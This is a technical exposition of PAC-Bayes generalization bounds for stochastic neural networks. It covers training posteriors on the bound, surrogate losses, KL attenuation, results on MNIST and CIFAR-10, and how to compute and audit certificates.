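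In a full network, the best factor for one unit depends on those of its neighbours. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that, for zero-mean Gaussian priors, the divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors and so has a single minimum. Their algorithm updates one unit at a time with an explicit formula and always converges to that minimum. A representation that removes the scaling entirely could give an even smaller divergence. They examine one that uses the signs of the weights and the products of the weights along each path through the network. But products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are dependent, so they consider the exact divergence intractable for all but toy networks.

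They tested the rescaling on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. It typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and halved the bounds, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. The two reductions are consistent, because the penalty in a square-root bound halves when the divergence falls to a quarter.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain would remain with a well-chosen prior. In the MNIST experiments the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior 0.03, and this difference alone added 3.0 nats per weight to the KL divergence before rescaling. Choosing the prior variance from a grid, as Dziugaite and Roy did, could probably have removed much of that while adding only a dozen nats in total. The CIFAR-10 experiments used prior standard deviations between 0.01 and 1, but all the priors had mean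 zero. The convexity proof does not cover a prior centred at the initial weights, and rescaling may help less with such a prior, because a network trained from those weights already has a scaling close to the prior's.

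## Training the posterior to minimise the bound

Dziugaite and Roy choose the posterior by gradient descent on a differentiable training error plus the square-root penalty. Their objective is

ĕ(w, s) + √(c/2), with c = ( KL(Q||P) + 2 ln( b ln(λ_max/λ) ) + ln( π²m/(6δ) ) ) / (m−1).

Dziugaite and Roy minimise the bound jointly over the posterior means w, the posterior variances s and the prior variance λ. The logarithm containing λ is the penalty for fitting the prior variance to the data. As before, b = 100 and λ_max = 0.1.

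The first term, ĕ(w, s), is the average over Q of the logistic loss on the training set. For a network output f and a label y of −1 or +1, this loss is ln(1 + exp(−yf)) / ln 2. The product yf, called the margin, is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. Gradient descent cannot minimise the 0-1 error directly because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The logistic loss falls smoothly, from 4.4 at a margin of −3 to 0.45 at 1 and 0.07 at 3. Dividing by ln 2 makes the loss 1 at a margin of zero, so it is never below the 0-1 loss. Apart from the rounding of λ to its grid, the objective is therefore an upper bound on the true error whenever the PAC-Bayes inequality holds, though it is looser than the final certificate.

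### Steps of the algorithm

Dziugaite and Roy first train an ordinary network by SGD for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. The optimisation of the bound then runs as follows:

1. Set the means w to the trained weights, each variance s to the absolute value |w| of its weight, and λ to e^(−6), or about 0.0025.
2. Draw a vector ξ of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and form the perturbed weights w + ξ√s.
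3. Compute the logistic loss of this one perturbed network on the training set and add √(c/2).
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to w, ½ ln s and ½ ln λ, and take a step downhill with the optimiser RMSprop.
5. Return to step 2 with a fresh ξ.

Dziugaite and Roy take 150,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and another 50,000 at 0.0001. They use no mini-batches at this stage, so each step is a full pass through the training set. The total of 200,000 passes is ten thousand times as many as the original training took.

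The distribution of ξ does not depend on w or s, so the gradient from one draw equals the gradient of ĕ(w, s) on average. Optimising over logarithms keeps the variances positive. RMSprop divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign.

The derivative of the KL divergence is (w−w₀)/λ with respect to a mean w, and s/λ − 1 with respect to ½ ln s. The penalty thus pulls every mean back towards its initial value and every variance s towards λ. For the weight from the previous section, with w₀ = 0.03, w = 0.08, s = 0.0016 and λ = 0.0025, the two derivatives are 20 and −0.36. At c = 0.0940, differentiating the square root multiplies them by 1.15/54,999, which gives 0.00042 and −0.0000075. The mean stays at 0.08 only if the logistic loss has a slope of −0.00042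 there. The derivative with respect to ½ ln s is negative, so the penalty favours slightly more noise.

A trained weight of 0.03 starts with noise of variance 0.03, or a standard deviation of 0.17, which is more than three times the prior's. This excess noise accounts for most of the two million nats at the start. RMSprop can bring such a weight's noise down to the prior's width in only about 1,250 steps at the higher learning rate.

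Dziugaite and Roy's pseudo-code contains two errors. It sets ½ ln s, rather than s, to |w|, which would make every variance about 1 and the initial divergence about 99 million nats. It also omits the minus sign that gradient descent needs in the update line. The steps above follow the description in their text instead.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use a simpler initialisation in their experiments with random priors. They set the posterior equal to the prior, with the same random means and variances, so the KL divergence starts at zero and grows during training. They train for 100 epochs in mini-batches of 250.

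### Gradient of the exact bound

Training can also follow the exact kl inverse. Let p = kl⁻¹(q|c), so that kl(q||p) = c. If a small change in the posterior alters q by dq and c by dc, then p must change by an amount dp that preserves the equation:

−a·dq + ( (p−q)/(p(1−p)) )·dp = dc, where a = ln( p(1−q) / (q(1−p)) ).

Here −a is the derivative of the binary divergence with respect to its first argument. Solving for dp and applying the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the posterior's parameters:

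∇p = ( p(1−p)/(p−q) )·( a∇q + ∇c ).

A program needs only the value of p, from Newton's method or bisection, and the gradients of q and c. The same a makes Catoni's bound equal to the kl inverse. Minimising Catoni's bound for a fixed a is equivalent to minimising aq + c, so a step on the exact bound has the same direction as a step on the currently tightest Catoni bound.

García-Pérez and colleagues credit Germain and colleagues (2009) with a special case of this gradient for linear classifiers, and write that more recent work seems to have overlooked the technique. But *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* derived and used both derivatives in 2018. In 2021, *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* explained how a library such as PyTorch can combine them automatically with the gradients of q and c, and Clerico,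 Deligiannidis and Doucet trained stochastic networks on the exact bound in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*.

Sign errors are common in print. The formula in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* makes the bound fall as the training error rises, and the last line of García-Pérez and colleagues' appendix makes it fall as the complexity term rises. The inverse increases in both arguments, so checking that both derivatives are positive catches either mistake.

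In practice, a noisy estimate of q appears to bias this gradient only slightly. For a network with a random prior, Clerico and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights and found that the slope of the exact bound varied by about 2 per cent either way over the range where most of the estimates of q fell.

### How the relaxation shifts the balance

For each value of the KL divergence, a posterior can reach some lowest training error, and these lowest errors form a curve. Every objective that rises with both q and c has its minimum somewhere on this curve. The position of the minimum depends on the ratio of the objective's slope in c to its slope in q.

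One more nat of divergence raises c by about 1/m, and one more training error raises q by 1/m. The ratio is therefore the number of training errors that must be corrected for each extra nat to keep the bound from rising. In the running example (q = 0.028, c = 0.0940), it is 1/a = 0.53 for the exact bound and 1.15 for the square root, so the square root gives complexity about 2.2 times as much weight as the exact bound does.

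| Objective | Errors that one nat must correct |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0.53 |
| q + c + √(2qc) | 0.60 |
| q + c | 1.00 |
| Quadratic, or λ form with the best λ | 1.13 |
| Plain square root | 1.15 |

An optimiser that minimises Pinsker's square-root bound will not make a change that adds 100 nats of KL divergence and corrects 80 training errors, even though that change would lower the certificate. It therefore stops too close to the prior, with too many training errors.

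Dziugaite and Roy also tried q + c as the objective, with a surrogate loss for q, and report that it "did not produce different results". The table helps explain why. Near the end of training, the ratio is 1 for q + c and 1.15 for the square-root objective, so the two should lead to similar posteriors.

García-Pérez and colleagues point out that a tighter formula helps training because its gradient has a better direction, not because its value is closer to the exact bound. The quadratic bound illustrates this because, in the running example, it is slightly tighter than the square-root bound but has almost the same ratio.

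### The surrogate loss

These ratios assume that the optimiser minimises the actual training error q, but it minimises a surrogate. If correcting one training error lowers the total surrogate loss by less than 1, each extra nat of KL divergence must correct more errors to lower the objective, so the effective weight on complexity rises. If the surrogate loss falls by more than 1 per corrected error, the weight falls. The logistic loss may lower the weight in this way, since a badly misclassified example can add several units to the total loss. This would offset some of the square root's bias.

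The surrogate in most later work has the opposite effect. For more than two classes, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, but the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore replace probabilities below 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻⁵ and divide the loss by ln(10⁵), about 11.5. A misclassified example whose correct class has probability 0.4 then counts as 0.08, not 1. In their MNIST runs on PAC-Bayes objectives with random priors, the 0-1 training error was about 3.4 to 3.5 times the surrogate. If the two remain proportional, this surrogate multiplies the effective weight on complexity by about the same factor, a larger distortion than the square root causes.

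García-Pérez and colleagues correct for the difference between the cross-entropy and the 0-1 error during training. They found that the two losses are roughly proportional over a run, and they estimate the factor k by dividing a rolling average of the 0-1 error by a rolling average of the cross-entropy. They then compute the slopes of the bound from the 0-1 error and replace ∇q with k times the gradient of the cross-entropy.

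Clerico and colleagues avoid the surrogate altogether. At each step they draw random weights for the hidden layers, but not for the last one. Given the activations of the last hidden layer, each output is a sum of Gaussian variables, with a mean M and a variance V that are easy to compute. With two classes, the probability of an error is

Φ( (M_wrong − M_right) / √(V_wrong + V_right) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This probability varies smoothly with the means and variances of the weights, so it has a useful gradient. For ten classes they have no such formula, but they estimate the probability and its gradient by sampling, without bias.

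They trained a four-layer convolutional network on all ten classes of MNIST, with a random prior, using four objectives with and without the surrogate. The resulting certificates on the 0-1 error were:

| Objective | Cross-entropy surrogate | 0-1 error directly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0.1495 | 0.1355 |
| Quadratic | 0.1594 | 0.1380 |
| λ form | 0.1606 | 0.1348 |
| Plain square root | 0.1916 | 0.1446 |

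Replacing the square root with the exact inverse while keeping the surrogate lowers the certificate by 4.2 percentage points. Removing the surrogate while keeping the square root lowers it by 4.7, and making both changes lowers it by 5.6. Without the surrogate, the choice among the first three objectives hardly matters. Each figure is the best from several settings, including different weights on the KL divergence, so tuning had probably already removed part of the distortion.

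### KL attenuation

The most common correction is to multiply the KL divergence in the training objective by a number η below 1. Blundell and colleagues introduced this in 2015 with Bayes by Backprop, which minimises the surrogate error plus η·KL(Q||P)/m. Researchers who use it usually call it KL attenuation. The certificate stays valid as long as it is computed with the full KL divergence.

García-Pérez and colleagues explain why it works. The gradient of every objective here is a weighted sum of ∇q and ∇c, so if a posterior minimises one objective, some η makes the gradient of any other objective zero there too. They assume without proof that this posterior is usually a minimum of the second objective as well. The required η is the ratio of the two weights on complexity. In the running example, it is 0.53/1.15 = 0.46 for the square root.

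The required η depends on its position in the formula. The value 0.46 multiplies the gradient of the penalty directly. If η is inside the root, as in Clerico and colleagues' √(ηc/2), it multiplies the gradient by √η, so the same correction requires η = 0.21. García-Pérez and colleagues prefer the name "KL modulation" because the best value can also be above 1.

Making η too small worsens the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with the quadratic objective, then again with η = 0.001 (0.0001 in their text). The training error fell from 0.054 to 0.033, but KL(Q||P)/m roughly doubled, from 0.104 to 0.217, and the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282. Test error also fell, so a user who cares more about accuracy than the guarantee may still prefer the second network.

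### Comparing objectives on MNIST

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the quadratic, λ and square-root objectives on all ten classes of MNIST, with 60,000 training images. Their fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units. With priors centred at the random initial weights, the results were:

| Objective | Training error | KL(Q\|\|P)/m | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.095 | 0.138 | 0.316 |
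| λ form | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.328 |
| Plain square root | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.330 |
| Bayes by Backprop, η = 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.686 | 0.552 |

The square-root objective produced the smallest divergence and, among the PAC-Bayes objectives, the largest training error, as expected from an objective that overweights complexity. Bayes by Backprop underweighted it. The certificates for the convolutional network followed the same order, at 0.217, 0.220, 0.228 and 0.365.

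The three PAC-Bayes objectives differ only slightly, and the bounds don't account for all of the differences. With the best λ, the λ form equals the quadratic bound, so perfect optimisation would have given both the same certificate. The gap between 0.316 and 0.328 must come from the optimisation, which alternated between the posterior and λ for the λ form.

García-Pérez and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same shape on the quadratic bound, on q + c + √(2qc) and on the exact inverse. They first used the plain cross-entropy surrogate, then added their correction for the 0-1 error, and finally tuned the KL weight as well. The certificates on the 0-1 error were:

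| Objective | Plain surrogate | Corrected | Corrected, KL weight tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| q + c + √(2qc) | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact inverse | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

With the plain surrogate, training on the exact inverse did worse than training on its relaxation q + c + √(2qc). At the surrogate error of 0.050 and complexity of 0.065 that the relaxation reached, its weight on complexity is 0.90 times its weight on surrogate error, compared with 0.75 times for the exact bound. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the relaxation gives complexity less weight than the exact bound does and so happens to compensate for the surrogate. The advantage may instead come from the choice of prior variance or from incomplete optimisation.

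After the correction, the exact inverse had the lowest certificate, but its lead of 0.004 over q + c + √(2qc) was smaller than the variation between random seeds (two standard deviations were 0.006 and 0.005). Tuning the KL weight removed the remaining differences. This agrees with the argument that the objectives differ mainly in how they weigh error against complexity. An objective with accurate weights removes the need to search over η, but does not seem to produce better posteriors.

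The certificate of 0.315 is also no real improvement on the 0.316 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained from the quadratic objective without attenuation. Oddly, the same objective gave García-Pérez and colleagues 0.425. If both groups scaled the cross-entropy alike, the objective is about 0.33 for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' posterior and about 0.20 for García-Pérez and colleagues'. The newer run therefore minimised the objective much better but got a worse certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the prior variance, learning rate and momentum that gave the best certificate on the 0-1 error, and this search may have compensated for the surrogate as tuning η does. A baseline from this literature is hard to interpret without knowing how its hyperparameters were chosen.

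### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so guessing errs 90 per cent of the time. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on it, with random priors and the correction for the 0-1 error:

| Network | Quadratic | q + c + √(2qc) | Exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 9,946 parameters | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| 4 layers, 315,722 parameters | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
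| 5 layers, 12,266 parameters | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

The choice of objective matters more here than on MNIST, especially for the five-layer network, where only the exact inverse gave a bound better than guessing. For larger networks, all three objectives gave vacuous bounds. Even the best bound is far from practical use, since it allows the network to misclassify almost three images in four.

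The paper's claim that these are the first non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds for neural networks is too broad. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified an error of 16.7 per cent with a prior learned from part of the training data, an approach that García-Pérez and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Even without a learned prior, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reached a bound of 58.2 per cent by compressing the network. It also applied an existing method for stochastic networks to CIFAR-10 and obtained a bound of 89.9 per cent, barely better than guessing. The new result in 2025 seems to be a clearly informative bound from a Gaussian posterior trained by gradient descent with a random prior.

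### Signs of failed training

Training can collapse to the prior, so that the KL divergence goes to zero and the training error stays at the level of guessing. This happened to the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with the quadratic bound and with q + c + √(2qc). The slopes of the bounds suggest that the first few nats of divergence are the hardest to gain, because they must correct the most training errors to lower the bound. At the prior, with an error of 0.9 and m = 50,000, c contains only the logarithmic term, about 0.0002. An extra nat must then correct about 15 training errors to lower the exact bound, 25 to lower the square-root bound and 48 to lower either of the two objectives that failed. These numbers drop quickly as the divergence grows. A smaller η early in training would reduce the number of corrections needed at the start.

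When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, there was nothing to learn, and they remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50 per cent while the KL divergence fell to near zero. After 500,000 steps, the stochastic network instead had a training error of 11 per cent and a divergence of 201,131 nats, so its objective was at least 0.11 + 1.35 = 1.46. By a rough calculation, a posterior equal to the prior would have had an objective of about 1.1, so the training run had not found the minimum.

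If the posterior variance grows too large, the loss jumps between draws and the network cannot learn. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that training was unstable with large prior variances and diverged at learning rates above 0.01, while very small prior variances kept the posterior from exploring. Monitoring s/λ, the ratio of posterior to prior variance, helps detect problems. At a minimum of the objective, any weight whose noise raises the surrogate loss has s below λ, so a large share of weights with s well above λ late in training is a warning sign. In Dziugaite and Roy's version, λ must also stay below λ_max = 0.1. As λ approaches that limit, the term 2 ln(b ln(λ_max/λ)) falls towards minus infinity and wrongly lowers the objective. Beyond the limit, the term is undefined.

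When the surrogate loss falls but the certificate rises, training appears to be going well, but the KL term is growing by more than the reduction in errors justifies. The clearest case is Bayes by Backprop, which has a training error of 0.024 but a certificate of 0.552. Even a falling certificate on the surrogate can mislead. When García-Pérez and colleagues corrected the exact objective for the 0-1 error, the certificate on the cross-entropy rose from 0.165 to 0.205, while the certificate on the 0-1 error fell from 0.356 to 0.325.

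The remedy is to compute the exact bound on the 0-1 error during training, with a rough estimate of q, and to keep the posterior that gives the lowest value. Clerico and colleagues do this after every epoch. Choosing among epochs, learning rates or values of η does not loosen the bound, because these choices affect only Q. Choosing among prior variances requires a union bound, but this adds only ln 7, or 1.9 nats, for the seven values in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' search.

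## Computing the certificate: Dziugaite and Roy's results on MNIST

After training fixes the posterior Q, Dziugaite and Roy still have to round the prior variance λ to its grid. They also have to bound the training error ê(Q), because they can only estimate it by drawing networks from Q.

### Two inversions in a row

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Round λ up or down to a grid value λ_max·e^(−j/b), where j is a whole number. Carry out the remaining steps for both neighbours and keep the one with the lower bound.
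2. With the rounded λ, compute KL(Q||P) and then c = ( KL(Q||P) + 2 ln j + ln(π²m/(6δ)) ) / (m−1), with δ = 0.025.
3. Draw n = 150,000 networks independently from Q, compute the error of each on the training set, and average the results to get ê_n.
4. Compute q⁺ = kl⁻¹( ê_n | ln(2/δ′)/n ), with δ′ = 0.01. This is an upper limit on ê(Q).
5. Compute kl⁻¹( q⁺ | c ). This is the certificate, an upper limit on e(Q).

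Steps 4 and 5 both compute the kl inverse with the same few Newton steps, but for different purposes. Step 4 bounds ê(Q) from the draws from Q, just as one would bound a coin's unknown bias from a series of tosses. It needs no KL divergence between prior and posterior because Q was fixed before the draws. Step 5 applies the PAC-Bayes theorem. It can use the upper bound q⁺ in place of ê(Q) because the kl inverse increases with the training error.

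The limit in step 4 fails with probability at most 0.01 over the draws of networks, and the PAC-Bayes inequality fails with probability at most 0.025 over the training set. By the union bound, the certificate holds with probability at least 0.965. Langford and Caruana devised this two-stage evaluation for their small networks and divided the total failure probability equally between the stages.

Requiring much higher confidence would increase the bound only slightly. If we allow each stage a failure probability of only one in a million, the bound for the 600-unit network rises from 0.161 to about 0.163.

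### What the sampling costs

With n = 150,000 and δ′ = 0.01, the complexity term of the first inversion is ln(200)/150,000, or 0.000035. Dziugaite and Roy put the resulting precision at 0.001 to 0.002. They report q⁺ for each network but not the sample average ê_n, which we can calculate from q⁺. For the 600-unit network, q⁺ is 0.028, which corresponds to a sample average of about 0.0266, so the first inversion added about 0.0014 to the training error.

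The second inversion roughly doubles this amount, because near q = 0.028 the exact bound rises by 1.93 for each unit of training error. If someone could compute ê(Q) exactly and found it to be 0.0266, the bound would be 0.158 instead of 0.161. With fewer draws the loss grows quickly:

| Networks drawn | Upper limit on ê(Q) | Bound on e(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
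| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.169 |
| 150,000 | 0.028 | 0.161 |

All four rows assume a sample average of 0.0266 and c = 0.0940. With 150,000 draws, using Hoeffding's inequality for the first stage would add 0.0039 to the training error, almost three times as much as the kl inverse would, and the final bound would become 0.166.

The relevant sample size is the number of networks drawn. Each network classifies all 55,000 training images, so the full evaluation involves more than eight billion classifications, but those made by one network share the same weights and are not independent. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, warn against counting them as if they were. The mistake matters most when few networks are drawn. Ten networks give 550,000 classifications, and treating these as independent would add only 0.0007 to an average error of 0.0266, for an upper limit of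 0.0273, while the correct upper limit from ten independent draws is 0.48.

By the same reasoning, the evaluation could use far fewer classifications. Langford and Caruana state their sampling bound for random networks that each classify one randomly chosen training example. Each outcome is then a coin toss with bias ê(Q), and the allowance for sampling error depends only on the number of tosses. So 150,000 networks that classify one image each give the same guarantee as 150,000 networks that classify all 55,000, with 1/55,000 of the classifications. The sample average would be noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.0004, but that is small compared with the allowance.

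### Data and networks

MNIST has ten classes, but Dziugaite and Roy use a form of the PAC-Bayes theorem that applies to two, so they labeled the digits 0 to 4 as 1 and the digits 5 to 9 as −1. The two classes are about equal in size. They used TensorFlow's split of the dataset, with 55,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and left the validation images unused.

Every network is fully connected, with rectified linear units in the hidden layers and a single linear output whose sign is the prediction. They have one, two or three hidden layers of 300, 600 or 1,200 units. The paper's first version, *Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes Bounds for Deep Networks* (2017), gives exact parameter counts, from 326,101 to 2,384,401. The smallest network has about six parameters for every training image and the largest has about 43.

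The initial training used 20 epochs of conventional SGD on the logistic loss, with mini-batches of 100 images, a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Biases started at 0.1 in the first layer and at zero elsewhere.

For the control experiment, Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with independent coin flips and trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units. SGD took 120 epochs to fit these labels almost perfectly. They also optimised the bound differently for this network, starting the posterior variances at a tenth of the absolute weights instead of at their full size and running the optimiser for 500,000 steps at the lower learning rate of 0.0001.

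### Results for all seven networks

The table gives the published values. "SGD" refers to the ordinary trained network and "stochastic" to the posterior Q.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | SGD error, train / test | Stochastic error, train / test | KL(Q\|\|P) | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,601 | 0.001 / 0.018 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,201 | 0.002 / 0.018 | 0.027 / 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
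| 300, 300 | 326,101 | 0.000 / 0.015 | 0.027 / 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,201 | 0.000 / 0.016 | 0.028 / 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,401 | 0.000 / 0.015 | 0.029 / 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,192,801 | 0.000 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 471,601 | 0.007 / 0.508 | 0.112 / 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 (not an error bound) |

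The stochastic training errors already include the allowance for sampling networks from Q, so anyone recomputing a bound from this table should start at the second inversion. The stochastic test errors are also upper limits that include this allowance, but they do not account for the random choice of the 10,000 test images, and accounting for it would add about 0.006.

On true labels, the stochastic training errors are all between 0.027 and 0.029, so the differences between the bounds come almost entirely from the KL divergence. The divergence grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. Widening a network with two layers from 300 to 1,200 units per layer multiplies the number of parameters by 7.3 and the divergence by 1.5. At a width of 600, each additional hidden layer adds 360,600 parameters and increases the divergence by between 1,300 and 1,400 nats. The average divergence per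 parameter falls from 0.018 nats in the smallest network to 0.0036 in the largest.

Dziugaite and Roy call it remarkable that the bounds grow so little. The bounds still grow, though, while the SGD networks' test errors stay level or fall slightly as depth increases. Ranking these architectures by their bounds would put the single-layer network of 600 units first, although its SGD test error ties for the highest. Dziugaite and Roy report one value per architecture and no variation between runs, so small differences may not mean much.

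Dziugaite and Roy also checked how far optimising the bound had moved the centre of Q from the SGD weights. For each network trained on true labels, they drew 10,000 weight vectors from Q and measured distances from the centre in units of each weight's noise. Every draw was farther from the centre than the SGD weights were, so they concluded that the region covered by Q contains the original solution.

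This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 471,601 independent weights, nearly all draws from Q lie at almost the same distance from its centre, equivalent to shifting each weight by one standard deviation. The SGD weights would have passed the test even if they were typically 0.99 standard deviations from the centre. For random labels, the SGD weights and the centre of Q differed significantly.

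### Rebuilding the 0.161

We can check the first row of the table with a few lines of arithmetic, apart from one missing input. Dziugaite and Roy do not report the final value of λ. Assume that it stayed near its starting value of e^(−6), for which j is about 370. The terms added to the KL divergence are then

2 ln 370 + ln( π² × 55,000 / (6 × 0.025) ) = 11.8 + 15.1 = 26.9 nats,

and the complexity term is

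c = (5,144 + 26.9) / 54,999 = 0.0940.

With q⁺ = 0.028, the second inversion gives kl⁻¹(0.028|0.0940) = 0.161, in agreement with the published bound. The stochastic network's test error is 0.034.

The assumption about λ hardly affects the bound. With the KL divergence fixed at its published value, the bound changes by less than 0.0003 between the largest λ on the grid and λ = 10⁻⁶. Almost all of the gap between the training error and the bound comes from the KL divergence of 5,144 nats. If the divergence were zero and everything else stayed the same, the bound would be about 0.033.

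The same calculation gives 0.171, 0.186 and 0.222 for the networks with two hidden layers. These are within 0.001 of the published values, and rounding the training errors to three decimals can explain the differences. The other two rows differ more. The published inputs give 0.174 for the single layer of 1,200 units, where the table has 0.179, and 0.206 for the three-layer network, where the table has 0.201.

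Rounding the training error changes these bounds by about 0.001 at most, and the choice of λ changes them by even less. The published bounds would require divergences of about 6,250 nats instead of 5,977 and about 7,540 instead of 7,861. The entries may come from different runs, or some may be misprints. Neither mismatch affects the main result, since every bound on true labels remains below 0.23, but the safer figure for the three-layer network is 0.207, the recomputed value rounded up.

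Each certificate holds separately with probability 0.965. The union bound guarantees only a 0.79 probability that all six certificates on true labels hold together. Dividing both failure probabilities by six would restore 0.965 for the whole set, while adding only 1.8 nats to each numerator and slightly increasing the allowance for sampling.

### The random-label control

On random labels every classifier has a true error of exactly 0.5, because each new label is a coin flip. The ordinary network fitted 99.3 per cent of its training labels but still erred on 50.8 per cent of the test labels. A correct procedure should not certify an error below 0.5, except with the small probability that the theorem allows, so the control mainly tests the implementation. A bound of 0.3, for example, would almost certainly have meant a bug or an invalid prior.

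The 1.352 in the table is not comparable with the other entries. Dziugaite and Roy report only the square-root term for this network, on the ground that the bound is vacuous if that term exceeds 1. The published divergence confirms this:

√( 201,131 / (2 × 54,999) ) = 1.352.

The logarithmic terms do not change the third decimal place. *Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes Bounds for Deep Networks* identified this entry as the complexity term c itself, but c is about 3.66.

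The exact inverse, kl⁻¹(0.112|3.66), is about 0.989, which is below 1 but much worse than guessing. The first version of the paper reports a bound of 1.0, which the Newton recipe returns in such cases.

The control also gives a sense of how large a divergence of 5,144 nats is. Since the true error on random labels is known, the PAC-Bayes inequality can limit the training error instead. With probability at least 0.975,

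kl( ê(Q) || 0.5 ) ≤ c

for every Q. With c = 0.0940, this rules out training errors below about 0.287. A stochastic network as close to its prior as the 600-unit one therefore cannot get more than about 71 per cent of 55,000 random labels right, whatever the training method. On the real labels, a network at that distance gets 97 per cent right.

For a training error of 0.112 on random labels, as in the control, c must be at least kl(0.112||0.5) = 0.342, which requires a divergence of about 18,800 nats. The optimiser's posterior has more than ten times this divergence. Incomplete optimisation probably explains part of the excess, and part may be unavoidable with independent Gaussian noise around a network of this kind. A better posterior could have reduced the exact bound on random labels, but not below 0.5 unless the theorem's inequality failed.

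### Auditing a published bound

Given the training error, the KL divergence, m and δ, a reader can repeat the second inversion, and the two mismatches in the table are a reason to do it. A matching number is still only a certificate if its inputs satisfy the theorem's conditions. These are the points to check:

1. **The data behind the prior.** The prior may depend on separate data, but the examples used for it must not count towards m. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a prior on half of MNIST's 60,000 training images, they computed the certificate on the other 30,000. The dependence can be hard to notice. In a talk, Roy and Džiugaitė (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, showed that Entropy-SGD, a training method that searches for flat minima, in effect optimises the mean of a PAC-Bayes prior on the training data. The standard bound is invalid for such a prior, and they proposed a modified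 method and theorem to correct for it.

2. **The loss.** A certificate on a rescaled cross-entropy is not a bound on the error rate. For their fully connected MNIST network with a random prior and the quadratic objective, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report both, at 0.203 for the cross-entropy and 0.316 for the 0-1 loss. Only the second limits the share of misclassified images.

3. **Exact or relaxed inverse.** A relaxed bound is valid but may be much too high. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) has an example with 96 examples and an observed error of 0.021, where the exact inverse gives 0.219. From the same complexity term, the square root would give about 0.314. A reported value of exactly 1 also deserves a second look. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, list the relaxed and exact bounds side by side for models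 tested on 100 examples. In one case the training error is 0.810, the relaxed bound 1.015 and the "exact" bound 1.000. The inverse that follows from these figures is 0.933, so their Newton routine probably returned 1 because its starting point was too high.

4. **The rounding of λ.** If the authors fitted the prior variance to the training data, the numerator must include a penalty for the choice, and they must recompute the KL divergence with the rounded λ. For MNIST the penalty of about 12 nats is negligible, but a bound without it is not a valid certificate. With 100 training examples, the same 12 nats would add 0.12 to c.

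5. **The sampling error.** Look for the number of networks drawn from Q and for a first inversion, or some other allowance. Pitas used 1,000 draws and left the allowance out of the plotted bounds as negligible. That is acceptable for comparing priors but not for a certificate, since 1,000 draws would raise the bound in the running example from 0.158 to 0.194. Kim and colleagues estimated training errors from ten draws and inserted the averages directly into the bound. One of their MNIST results has a training error of 0.130 and a bound of 0.345. With the first inversion at δ′ = 0.01, the bound would be about 0.83, or 0.39 if 1,000 draws gave the same average. The error of their estimate may well be small, because networks drawn from a narrow posterior behave alike, but the stated confidence does not cover it.

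6. **The number of settings tried.** In the PAC-Bayes inequality, only settings that affect the prior require a union bound, which is usually cheap. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations would add at most ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or 0.0006, to the complexity term. The sampling stage is different, because its guarantee covers only a Q chosen before the draws. If someone compares 600 posteriors by their sampled training errors and reports the best, they must either draw a fresh sample for the winner, as Ariq and colleagues advise, or divide δ′ by 600. With 150,000 draws per posterior, dividing δ′ raises the allowance in the running example from 0.0014 to about 0.0021.

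## Judging what a non-vacuous bound shows

A bound on a network's error can guarantee users a maximum failure rate, and it can help explain why a network with more weights than training examples predicts well on new data. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds give weak guarantees, but they are of interest because they partly explain why such networks predict well.

### Comparison with a held-out test

The usual certificate comes from examples that played no part in training. If a classifier h mislabels a fraction q of n such examples, then with probability at least 1−δ

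e(h) ≤ kl⁻¹( q | ln(1/δ)/n ).

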